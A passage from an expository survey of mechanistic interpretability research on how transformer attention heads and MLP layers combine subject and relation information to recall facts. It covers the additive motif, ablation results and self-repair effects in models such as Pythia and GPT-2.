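Misfiring follows from how attention works. Jordan's name comes before the question, so the question can change how much attention a head gives the name but not, apart from the final rescaling, what the head copies from it. Suppose a sport head would add 2 to the logit of "basketball" if it gave all its attention to Jordan's name. With an attention share of 0.8 it adds 1.6, and with 0.1 it adds 0.2, but no share makes it promote "USA" instead. A model could therefore prevent misfiring only by turning the head's attention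 away from the name whenever the question isn't about sport.

The attention of head L22H17 depended on who the subject was but hardly on the question. On prompts that asked for Jordan's sport, country, language and other attributes, it attended strongly to his name every time. It attended less to the names of athletes from other sports.

### Two accounts of selection

Geva and colleagues propose that heads extract only the requested attribute. If so, a head that extracts countries should attend to the subject mainly when the requested attribute is a country.

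Chughtai and colleagues found little of this. Some subject heads attended differently depending on the relation, but mostly in ways the researchers could not interpret. The heads' attention matched the requested attribute in only a few cases, all involving countries. For example, L17H2 attended more to Jordan's name when the requested attribute was a country or a city. The researchers consider this a real instance of the mechanism proposed in the earlier study, but relatively unimportant in the prompts they examined.

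Their original goal would have required more selection. A model probably knows more kinds of facts than it has heads, so they wanted to find heads that extract different things in different combinations. Suppose A, B and C are three kinds of attribute, and two heads write

X = A + 2B − 2C

Y = A − 2B + 2C

If the question makes both heads read from the subject, the sum is 2A. If only X reads, B gets the highest score, and if only Y reads, C does. Two heads can therefore serve three relations if the question controls which of them read. The researchers concluded that the model doesn't recall facts this way, because the relation had too little influence on the heads in their experiments.

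The two studies measured different things. The extraction rate uses the output of a whole attention layer, which sums what all its heads read from every position. Suppose one head reads Italy and Rome from the subject, and another head in the same layer reads Italy and Spain from the relation words. Italy could then rank first in the layer's output, and the prompt would count as an extraction event, although neither head selected the answer.

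The knockout results are also consistent with both accounts. Hiding the non-subject positions more than halved the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL. If heads read selectively, the rate could have dropped because the final token no longer had the information to form its query. If the answer comes from a sum, the rate could have dropped because the relation words' own contribution to that sum was missing.

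Recording the attention of single heads can show that a head such as L22H17 keeps reading from the subject even when this isn't needed. But this evidence comes from one small model and a limited set of prompts, and the researchers concentrated on heads with large direct contributions to the answer. They could have missed selection that happens through many small shifts in attention, and the variation they could not interpret might be part of such selection. They could also have missed heads that read selectively and pass the result to later layers.

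Both accounts can therefore be partly right. The question may change how strongly each head reads from the subject, while each head still copies a whole group of related attributes. For example, L17H2's attention helps to distinguish questions about places from questions about sport, but it cannot distinguish a country from a city.

Ravfogel and colleagues show that attention can perform complete selection, using a construction with one head per relation. They also describe a version with two heads per layer and 1 + log R layers for R relations. Its first layer copies information from the subject to the relation token, so a network could in principle also read this information first and select from it in later layers.

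### Selective reading in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly that the relation controls the answer. In *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Wang and Xu (2025) first used a form of causal tracing to find where Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B encode the subject and the relation. Almost all the vectors that encode the relation were at the relation words, in early to middle layers.

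They then swapped these vectors between prompts. For instance, they could take the vectors for "capital" from a prompt about another country and insert them into a prompt that asks for a different fact about France. If the relation vectors work independently of the subject, the model should now answer "Paris". Across six relations, the model gave the expected answer in about 92% to 95% of cases. Replacing only the subject's vectors worked in 92% to 97% of cases.

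The results were similar whether the relation or the subject came first. When the subject comes first, the new relation vectors cannot change the subject's vector, so the model must use the same information about France differently. The experiment doesn't show how, because Wang and Xu did not examine individual heads. The new relation could redirect the heads that read from the subject, or it could add a list of capitals to a sum that already favours Paris.

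Other studies suggest that different heads matter for different questions. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used activation patching and found that one group of heads was most important for naming the language of a book and another for classifying animals. This result also fits both accounts, because a sport head would rank as unimportant for a question about animals even if it read from the subject as strongly as it does for a question about sport.

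Popovič and Färber found weaker evidence with probes. Given everything the heads wrote, a probe identified which of five relations the model was expressing with about 90% accuracy. Given only what the heads had read from the last token of the first entity, it was about 65% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. What heads read from the subject therefore carries some information about the relation. However, the prompt mentioned the relation before the name, so the subject's vector could already contain information about the relation, and the entity's type also narrows down the options.

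Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested a larger and more recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, on different tasks using identical passages. One task required the model to identify the passage's language and look it up in a table. Another asked a yes-or-no question that didn't require the language. Mazaheri replaced one attention layer's output at the answer position with its output for a passage in a different language. On a logarithmic scale, the new language's rank rose 16.5 times as much when the task required identifying the language.

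What the task required strongly affected which information attention moved, but some information about the language arrived even when the task did not require it. In the yes-or-no version, a linear probe at the same position identified the language 57.5% of the time, compared with about 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. This result may not carry over to factual recall, because the language of a passage is not a stored fact about a named subject and only every fourth layer of this model uses standard attention.

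Niwa and colleagues provide the most direct test on facts. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they changed the relation in prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", for instance by replacing "played for" with "was attending". They then measured how the attention to the last subject token was divided among the heads of each layer:

D = ½ Σ |π(h) − π′(h)|, summed over the heads h in a layer

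Here π(h) is head h's share of the layer's total attention to that token with the original relation, and π′(h) is its share with the new one. If two heads have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 before the change and 0.3 and 0.7 after it, D is 0.5. D measures only changes in how the layer's attention to the subject is divided among its heads, not changes in the total.

At every layer of all four models, changing the relation shifted the heads' shares of attention far more than changing the year did. The year is a weak baseline because it comes before the name and has already influenced the subject's vector. The result still contradicts the idea of a fixed division of attention among heads. The measured shifts could include small changes spread across many heads, which are hard to interpret one head at a time.

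The researchers also tested whether these heads affect the answer. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what those heads read from the last subject token. To avoid circularity, they chose the heads without looking at the answers and tested them on facts not used to choose them.

| Heads whose reading from the subject was removed | Correct answers that changed |
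|---|---|
| Most sensitive to the relation | 52–67% |
| Random heads from the same layers with contributions of similar size | 8–12% |
| Most sensitive to the year | 2–5% |

The answer therefore depends most on the heads that respond to the question. This suggests that selective reading plays a larger role than it appeared to in the Pythia experiments. The models here are newer and larger than the Pythia models, and each prompt included five solved examples, so either difference could have contributed to the result.

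The ablation removed everything these heads read from the subject, not just the part that changed with the question. A stricter test would keep each head's attention to the subject at the level it had for a different relation, and check whether the model still answers correctly. Niwa and colleagues also didn't measure which other attributes these heads write, so a head that reads more from Ronaldo's name when the prompt is about his club might also promote Portugal.

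## What attention heads and MLP layers add from the relation words

When the subject head L17H2 attends to "Colosseum", it raises the logits of both Rome and Italy. The relation words "is in the country of" can determine which one fits, because they specify a country. Some attention heads attend to these words and raise the logits of many countries at once, and the MLP layers at the final token have a similar effect. Both effects depend little on which building the prompt names.

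### Relation heads

Chughtai and colleagues found relation heads in Pythia-2.8b for relations as different as sports and nutrition. To see what these heads add, they ranked the whole vocabulary by each head's direct contribution to each word and picked out relevant words from the top 50. The table gives examples for the most important relation head on each prompt.

| Prompt (after "Fact:") | Top words | Correct answer | Other candidates |
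|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan plays the sport of | games, roles | basketball (31st) | soccer (6th), tennis (9th), football (14th) |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | territory, territories | France (11th) | England (5th), Netherlands (9th), Germany (16th) |
| England has the capital city of | city, cities | London (8th) | Paris (25th), Delhi (31st), Dublin (35th) |
| Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of | University, university | Cambridge (23rd) | UCLA (22nd), Yale (33rd), Harvard (41st) |

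General words such as "territory" and "city" rank first, so a relation head seems to promote a whole topic, and individual answers rank high because they belong to it. The topic can be wider than the relation. The head for sports promotes other things people play, such as the violin (ranked 28th), as well as ballet (17th). A second head on the same prompt promotes chess, opera, guitar and JavaScript.

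The correct answer has no consistent advantage. France ranks below England and the Netherlands, and basketball ranks below football and tennis. London ranks above the other capitals, but a head may promote a famous city on every prompt. Across prompts about different countries, each head promoted some cities more than others, but these differences hardly changed with the country. Part of the remaining variation comes from the rescaling before the output layer, which differs slightly between prompts.

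One relation head can also serve several relations. L13H31 contributes to questions about both sports and countries. Across 10,000 more varied prompts, it mostly promoted words like "locations", "places", "cities" and "positions". The researchers suggest that sports fit this pattern because a word like "basketball" can begin the name of a place, such as "basketball stadium".

In the patching test described earlier, swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between athletes caused no loss on average. Swapping them between countries did not lower the average probability of the correct answer either, but it slightly reduced that answer's logit lead over the other subject's answer. These heads may therefore carry a little information about the subject. The swap also tended to help on prompts where the model had given the correct answer a low probability, so the average could hide losses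 on other prompts.

Raising every country's score by the same amount helps the model choose Italy over Rome, which L17H2 alone would not do reliably, but it cannot help the model choose between Italy and Spain.

### MLP layers at the final token

MLP layers look up facts about the subject at the last subject token, but their direct effect at the final token is much less specific. Chughtai and colleagues summed the outputs of all the MLP layers at the final token and again ranked the vocabulary. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the top tokens were "Niger", "Burk" (the beginning of Burkina Faso), "Georgia", "Aust" and "Eston", and France was not in the top 50. For the capital of England, Budapest and Oslo came first, and London was not in the top 50.

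The MLP layers seem to cover a wider range of answers than any single relation head. Burkina Faso wasn't on the researchers' list of countries. The layers also raised the correct answer less than the other answers the researchers compared it with. The list for England includes Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds, which might reflect the subject, but the layers' preferences for particular cities changed little across prompts about different countries.

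When the researchers swapped all the MLP outputs at the final token between prompts about different athletes, the model named the sport just as well on average. For some other relations, the MLP outputs had an important indirect effect that depended on the subject, so the MLP layers do more than raise the whole class of answers. The researchers did not explain these cases.

It is also unclear how the MLP layers get information about the relation. They might respond to what the relation heads write, or to relation information already in the final token's vector. The study did not test these possibilities or examine individual neurons, which probably promote narrower groups of answers than a whole layer does.

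### From a country to its capital

Other work describes a more active role for the MLP layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming capitals. They found that in a key step, a vector is often added to the residual stream, typically by MLP layers. Before this step, the residual stream at the final token decodes to the country, and afterwards it decodes to the capital. The model behaves as if it first found the argument X and then applied a function, get_capital(X).

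*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examined this process in more detail, mainly in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The prompts combined 15 countries with 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, copied the country's name to the final token. L9H8 also converted some countries directly into their capitals.

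To find out what the MLP layers do with the heads' outputs, the researchers approximated each MLP output as a weighted sum:

MLP(l) ≈ b + Σ w(h) · head(h) + w(r) · x(l−1)

Here head(h) is the output of head h in the same layer, x(l−1) is the residual stream before the layer, and b is a constant vector. A positive weight means that the MLP layer amplifies a head's output, and a negative weight means that the layer cancels part of that output. When the researchers replaced every MLP output with this approximation, the average logit of the correct capital hardly changed (13.08 compared with 13.15).

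In layer 9, L9H8 had the highest weight, 0.08, so the MLP layer added another 8% of that head's output. Only one other head had a positive weight, and the lowest weight was −0.64. The amplification is slight, and L9H8 stands out mainly because the MLP layer cancels part of most other heads' output.

The capital becomes more probable than the country after the MLP in layer 10. To see why, Lv and colleagues projected the constant b onto the plane that contains the output directions for the country and the capital. Within this plane, b pointed roughly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. For the MLP layer's full output, the similarity was only 0.361. These values describe only direction within the plane, so they don't measure how strongly either one favors the capital or include anything outside the plane.

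The logit lens misses this effect. When the researchers decoded the MLP output on its own, both the country and the capital had a probability of about zero. But a vector can change the difference between two tokens' scores without ranking either token highly. Suppose it gives Paris a score of −1 and France a score of −3, while many other tokens score 10. Decoded alone, the vector gives Paris and France almost no probability, but adding it to the residual stream still raises Paris's score by 2 points relative to France's. This is a reason to be cautious about any list of an MLP layer's top tokens, including those from Pythia.

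Lv and colleagues found similar steps in other models, with some exceptions. In Llama-2-7B, the constants in layers 19 and 22 pointed from the country to the capital, with similarities of 0.88 and 0.77. In OPT-1.3B, for a prompt about the capital of England, the constant in one MLP layer pointed from "England" much more towards "not" (0.778) than towards "London" (0.1), which would fit a sentence beginning "the capital of England is not".

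The last layer can lower the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, this layer's attention heads mostly read from the first token and promote common words such as "and", while its MLP pushes the prediction towards an average token. Suppressing both effects raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. The researchers suggest that this hedging protects the model from large losses when a confident prediction is wrong.

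The Pythia and GPT-2 accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Since b is the same for all 15 countries, it can lower countries and raise capitals as groups, but it cannot favour Paris over Rome. The MLP layers in Pythia also raise a whole class of answers. The information that selects Paris has to come from elsewhere, such as the capitals that L9H8 writes. The constant in the linear maps that Rohweder and colleagues studied similarly specifies the kind of answer, while another term supplies the associations with the subject.

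In Lv and colleagues' account, heads mainly deliver the country's name, which an MLP layer then helps turn into a capital, whereas Chughtai and colleagues emphasise heads that deliver the attributes themselves. L9H8 does some of both, so this may be a difference of degree. Lv and colleagues also describe MLP layers as reacting to individual heads, which the summed MLP outputs in the Pythia study cannot show. The two studies have no model in common, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the difference comes from the models.

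### Heads that read both

A mixed head reads from both the subject and the relation words, and adds the two results. The earlier example, L22H15, did this for sports. In Pythia-2.8b, L23H22 does it for countries, languages and nationalities. The table shows what L23H22 contributes on "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", using the highest-scoring variant of each word.

| Token | From "The Eiffel Tower" | From the relation words | Whole head |
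|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.176 | 0.416 | 1.589 |
| French | 1.229 | 0.305 | 1.531 |
| Paris | 1.081 | 0.347 | 1.427 |

The name alone puts "French" ahead of "France" by 0.053. The relation words add 0.111 more to "France" than to "French", enough to reverse the order. Both contributions pass through the same copying matrix, so the difference between them comes from the vectors the head reads and the attention it gives each one.

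The Colosseum example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The name puts "Italy" only 0.006 ahead of "Italian", and the relation words add another 0.072 to that gap. The relation words therefore account for almost all of the gap in the head's output, even though the name contributes about three times as much as they do to "Italy" overall.

Some mixed heads fit the question less well. For the Colosseum, L26H8 adds more to "Rome" (1.206) than to "Italy" (1.072). For the Taj Mahal, its top token is "Paris", though it adds only 0.208. L17H30 seems to specialise in players and things that people play, so on the question about Jordan's sport it adds 1.716 to "players" and 0.782 to "basketball". L18H25 promotes words for transport and consumables. The researchers think it contributes to questions about sport because some sport words also belong to these categories, such as "golf", which is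 also the name of a car.

Some of these heads therefore help with a relation only because their own category overlaps with it. They raise the correct answer's score but may raise an unsuitable word's score even more.

### How subject information reaches the relation words

What L23H22 reads from "is in the country of" favours France for the Eiffel Tower, Italy for the Colosseum and India for the Taj Mahal. The phrase is the same in each prompt, so heads in earlier layers must already have copied some information about the building to the relation words. Chughtai and colleagues call this subject-to-relation propagation.

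They tested it with the same knockout as for L22H15, blocking attention to the subject from all but the last relation word. For the Colosseum, Italy fell from first to 16th among the tokens that L23H22 promoted from the relation words. For the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal, the correct country stayed first. This may be because the last relation word, which is also the final token of the prompt, could still attend to the subject.

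Across six mixed heads with three prompts each, the correct answer's rank fell in 11 cases, rose in three and stayed the same in four. The average drop was 167 places, but most of that came from one case in which the answer was already ranked below 22,000th and fell another 2,860 places. Without that case, the average drop is nine places. The effect is real for some heads and prompts, but very uneven.

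Propagation seems more important in Pythia-6.9B than in the smaller Pythia-2.8B. In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads mostly treat all members of a class alike. In Pythia-6.9B, they often promote the correct answer while attending only to the relation words. For example, L26H6 promotes basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Blocking attention from the relation words to the subject made the head promote the same set of sports for every player.

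The proposed explanation is that an earlier head copies facts about the athlete from the athlete's name to the word "sport". L26H6 then reads from that position both a general list of sports and an extra contribution for the correct one. The label "relation head" therefore describes only where L26H6 reads, since its output also depends on the athlete.

This suggests that larger models combine the two sources earlier, before the information reaches the final token. The evidence is limited to examples from two model sizes in one family, with no measurement of how often this happens. Combining the sources earlier also depends on word order. In "The capital of France is", the causal mask prevents "capital" from receiving any information about the country.

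### Neurons that respond to a relation

Information about the relation also affects neurons in the MLP layers. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 12 relations, including a company's CEO and a star's constellation. For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and four times as many prompts about other relations. They ranked the neurons by how well each neuron's average output over a prompt separated the two groups.

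The researchers selected the top 3,000 neurons for each relation and set their outputs to zero. They define a neuron broadly, as any output of the three matrices in an MLP layer, so 3,000 is about 0.4% of the total in the smaller model. Accuracy on 50 facts not used to select the neurons fell noticeably for most relations. Setting the outputs of 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference.

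Since the test facts had different subjects, the damage cannot come from neurons that recognise particular people or companies. But when a relation has few possible answers, some answers must repeat across facts. The data contain only five sports, for instance, so some of the selected neurons could respond to an answer such as basketball rather than to the relation.

Most of these neurons were in the middle layers, and they appear to work together. One test used 103 prompts that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but not with 3,000. Switching off only the extra 2,000 neurons caused errors on just 25 of these prompts. Relations also differed greatly in how many neurons they depended on. Switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 switched off.

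Different relations share some neurons. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport strongly affected answers about playing positions, but not the other way round. The researchers suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can identify the position. In a few cases, switching off one relation's neurons improved answers about another. For example, switching off those for a company's CEO slightly improved answers about its headquarters.

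These results support the idea that part of the computation depends on the relation rather than the subject, but they don't show that the neurons promote a class of answers at the final token. Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole prompt and switched the neuron off at every position. It could therefore matter because it helps the model recognise the question rather than because it promotes answers.

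The study also used large groups of neurons, but more recent work suggests that single neurons can be informative. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to split a model's vectors into simpler parts.

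### Detecting the relation from the heads' outputs

Probes can help measure how much information about the relation reaches the position where the model produces the answer. Popovič and Färber trained probes to distinguish between five relations at a time, using five examples of each. The table shows the range of probe accuracy across their four Llama and Qwen models. Guessing would give 20%.

| Information available to the probe | Accuracy |
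|---|---|
| The output of every head, kept separate | 89.7–91.1% |
| The full attention state, not split by head | 75.1–86.8% |
| What each head read from the first entity's last token | 64.6–65.3% |
| The same information, added up over heads | 59.6–60.2% |

The gap between about 90% and 65% suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from other positions in the prompt. Keeping the heads separate also helps, which fits the idea that different heads carry different kinds of information. But this requires enough examples. With only one example per relation, probes on separate heads were about 38% to 43% accurate, compared with 59% to 66% for the full attention state.

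The 65% figure may understate how much the model reads from the subject. In one sentence about Norse mythology, the dataset marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but the token-level scores point to "Jörmungandr", which names the same creature earlier in the sentence. A probe that receives only what the heads read from "Serpent" would miss the information from "Jörmungandr".

When the probe had to choose between 16 relations, it detected some almost perfectly and others poorly in Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the probe's predictions for a relation that are correct with the share of that relation's examples that the probe finds.

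| Relation | Distinct answers in Wikidata | Average number of relations linking the two entities | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99.2% |
| Original language of a film or TV show | 783 | 1.00 | 90.3% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76.1% |
| Follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 69.8% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 46.5% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40.7% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 39.8% |

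Relations tended to be easier to detect when they had fewer possible answers, when their two entities had no other relation to each other, and when the example sentences expressed them in similar words. Probes also did better when their evidence came from a small number of heads.

These properties often occur together, so Popovič and Färber could not determine which ones matter. The number of possible answers alone does not explain how easily a relation is detected, since "follows" has more than four times as many as "mother" but is easier to detect. Several relations between the same two entities might be active at once and overlap in the residual stream, making them difficult for a linear probe to separate. The model could still select the right answer in later layers, so it does not necessarily have trouble using a relation that a probe fails to detect easily.

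## How the contributions sum to one answer

On the Colosseum prompt, subject heads raise the scores of Italy and Rome, relation heads and MLP layers raise the scores of Italy and many other countries, and mixed heads do some of both. Chughtai and colleagues argue that Italy gets the highest score because all these components raise its score. They call this pattern the additive motif.

### Three conditions

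In their definition, a model reaches an answer additively if it meets three conditions:

- Several components each directly raise the correct answer's logit, relative to the average over the vocabulary.
- These components differ in kind, meaning that they have clearly different effects on the other tokens.
- Their effects overlap on the correct answer, so that the sum favours it even where no single component ranks it first.

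Every transformer computes its logits by adding up its components' outputs, so finding several components that raise the right answer is not enough to show that the sum helps choose it. If one head had already selected Italy and five others duplicated its output, adding them together would only make the model more confident in a choice that each head had made alone. The requirement that components differ in kind rules this out. The sum then helps choose the answer through the overlap between the components' outputs, since a head that raises Italy and Rome equally cannot choose between them.

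A component can still rank the answer first by itself under the definition, as the mixed head L23H22 does with France for the Eiffel Tower. Chughtai and colleagues also make the stronger claim that each mechanism is insufficient alone and that their sum is much more reliable.

### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented to show how the sum works. The subject adds 2 to the logits of Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 2 to those of Italy, Spain and France. The probabilities are for a vocabulary of only these four tokens.

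| Token | Logit from subject | Logit from relation | Sum | Probability from subject alone | Probability from relation alone | Probability from sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Neither source can identify Italy, but their sum can. The softmax function turns each logit into an exponential, and exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b), so adding logits multiplies odds. The subject makes Italy 7.4 times as probable as Spain but no more probable than Rome. The relation makes it 7.4 times as probable as Rome but no more probable than Spain. After multiplication, Italy leads both by a factor of 7.4. In general,

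p(v) ∝ p(v from subject) × p(v from relation)

A token scores high only if both sources give it a reasonable probability, so the sum acts as a soft intersection of the two candidate sets.

The intersection is soft because no token is ever excluded. If the subject contributed 5 to Rome instead of 2, Rome would beat Italy 5 to 4 even though it isn't a country. The right answer can also win without ranking first on either list. If the subject contributed 2.5 to Rome and the relation contributed 2.5 to Spain, Italy would come second on both lists and still win with 4.

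Multiplying every logit by the same number greater than one makes the model more confident in its top answer without changing the order. Doubling every logit in the table raises Italy's probability from 0.71 to 0.95. The effect is larger with a realistic vocabulary. If another 50,000 tokens had a logit of zero, Italy's probability would be about 0.001 with the logits in the table, but 0.99 if those logits were four times as large. A model therefore benefits from many contributions to the same answer. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this also means promoting some wrong answers along the way does little harm, as long as the right one ends up with a large enough lead.

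They illustrate the idea with a network that has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise every multiple of 6. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5. The score is then 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 7. Only multiples of 6 get a positive score, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

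The researchers speculate that models tend to develop such solutions because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one long chain of steps. They point to earlier results in toy models, but don't test this explanation for factual recall.

### Wrong candidates near the top

If the model adds up two lists, words on only one of them should also score well. The earlier examples of Rome for the Colosseum and CBE for Stephen Hawking fit this prediction. The table gives ranks for five more prompts in Pythia-2.8b, which ranked the correct answer first each time.

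| Prompt (after "Fact:") | Answer | Other relation attributes | Other subject attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football | golf (3rd), baseball (4th), hockey (6th) | quarterback (5th), NFL (24th), Gisele Bündchen (35th) |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France | Belgium (2nd), China (14th), Germany (15th) | Paris (3rd), Europe (13th), Seine River (348th) |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester | Cambridge (2nd), Edinburgh (3rd), California Institute of Technology (7th) | computer science (14th), Bletchley Park (30th), England (39th) |
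| Pasta has the primary macronutrient of | carbohydrates | protein (4th), fiber (5th), fat (13th) | macaroni (50th), fettuccine (55th), spaghetti (218th) |
| England has the capital city of | London | Kuala Lumpur (36th), Beijing (41st), Dublin (44th) | Queen Elizabeth (220th), English (237th), football (338th) |

Turing broke codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, but it is not a university, so its rank probably comes from his name. The relation attributes usually rank higher than the subject attributes, which suggests that the relation words and the MLP layers strongly influence the final list. The prompt about England fits less well, since its best alternatives of both kinds rank much lower.

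These ranks are consistent with addition but don't prove it, because a model that selected the answer in some other way could also leave the rejected candidates with high scores.

### How much each mechanism adds

All three types of head are common among the heads that contribute most. Chughtai and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest direct contributions on each of their 106 prompts and found that 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. The balance varied between relations. For an athlete's sport, the top ten consisted of two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. For a landmark's country, it consisted of four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

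They also divided up the correct answer's logit across the whole dataset:

| Mechanism | Share of the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% |
| Relation heads | 24% |
| Mixed heads | 27% |
| MLP layers | 30% |

No single mechanism dominates, but the calculation leaves out several components that suppress the correct answer. If the helpful components add 12 to a logit and the suppressive ones subtract 2, a head that adds 3 supplies 25% of the helpful total but 30% of the final logit. Suppression may also be hard to separate from promotion. On questions with several answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that most attention heads contribute moderately both to promoting answers and to suppressing those the model has already given.

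A mechanism's share of the logit also doesn't measure how much the mechanism helps to choose the answer. In the constructed example, the relation supplies half of Italy's logit and all of its lead over Rome, but none of its lead over Spain. The relation heads and MLP layers in Pythia supply 54% of the correct answer's logit, but they also raise many wrong answers by as much or more. So the subject heads may matter more for choosing between countries than their 18% share suggests.

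### Removing one mechanism at a time

To test whether each mechanism is necessary, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. They report results for eight of the ten relations. The last four columns show how much the loss increased.

| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
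|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the capital city of | 1.41 | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Plays in the league called | 1.58 | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |
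| Is a product by the company of | 0.75 | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| Is from the country of | 1.16 | 197% | 235% | 101% | 256% |

Some of these increases are very large. For a landmark's country, removing the relation heads raises the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, which lowers the probability of the right answer from about 0.60 to less than 0.02. For four relations, the largest increase comes from removing the MLP layers. For two it comes from removing the relation heads, for one the mixed heads, and for one the subject heads.

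The researchers conclude that removing any mechanism significantly harms performance, but two of the results are weak. Removing subject heads increased the loss by only 16.7% for an athlete's sport, and removing relation heads increased it by only 10.9% for macronutrients. The mixed heads also read from the athlete's name, so the sports result doesn't show that the model hardly uses the name. For macronutrients, the MLP layers may promote nutrients strongly enough without the relation heads.

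The percentages are hard to compare across relations because the losses before removal differ. Removing subject heads increased the loss by 250% for a landmark's country and by 191% for macronutrients, but the absolute increases were about 1.3 and 3.0. The table also doesn't include results for removing random groups of components, so it doesn't show how much of the increase depends on which components the researchers chose.

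### Self-repair

Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct contributions because they wanted to limit self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts.

One study compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which the researchers measured by replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. But the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

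Changes in other layers explain the difference in two ways. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also tend to lower the score of the highest-scoring token, and they did this less when layer 18 no longer promoted that token.

This hides a component's importance. For example, suppose an attention layer adds 2 to Italy's logit. When that layer is removed, a later attention layer adds an extra 0.8 and an MLP layer subtracts 0.6 less than usual. Italy's logit then falls by only 0.6, because later layers have made up for 70% of the loss. These numbers are invented, but McGrath and colleagues found a similar percentage for the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest.

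Self-repair is too irregular to correct for with a fixed factor. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the researchers define it for a single head as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses that effect but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that self-repair varies greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeds the head's original effect.

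According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some apparent self-repair occurs because later components stop counteracting the removed component, not because they take over its work. For example, if a head adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron normally responds by subtracting 1, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla fit this description better than attention layer 20 does.

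There is also evidence of real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for components that become important only after others are removed. When GPT-2 small completed sentences like the one about John and Mary, the method distinguished the known backup heads from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Preventing the selected heads from responding after the removal sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, so their response helped repair the loss.

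Both findings raise a problem for the additive account, whose definition requires components to contribute independently. If an MLP layer pushes Italy down because earlier heads have pushed it up, its contribution depends on theirs. Removing only direct contributions cannot reveal this dependence.

### Layers that cancel each other

Components also depend on each other when none has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, so if two contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

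Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or mutually reinforcing information, as expected if contributions simply add up. The reversals were absent early in OLMo 7B's training and appeared by about a fifth of the way through, so they weren't a fixed property of the architecture. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

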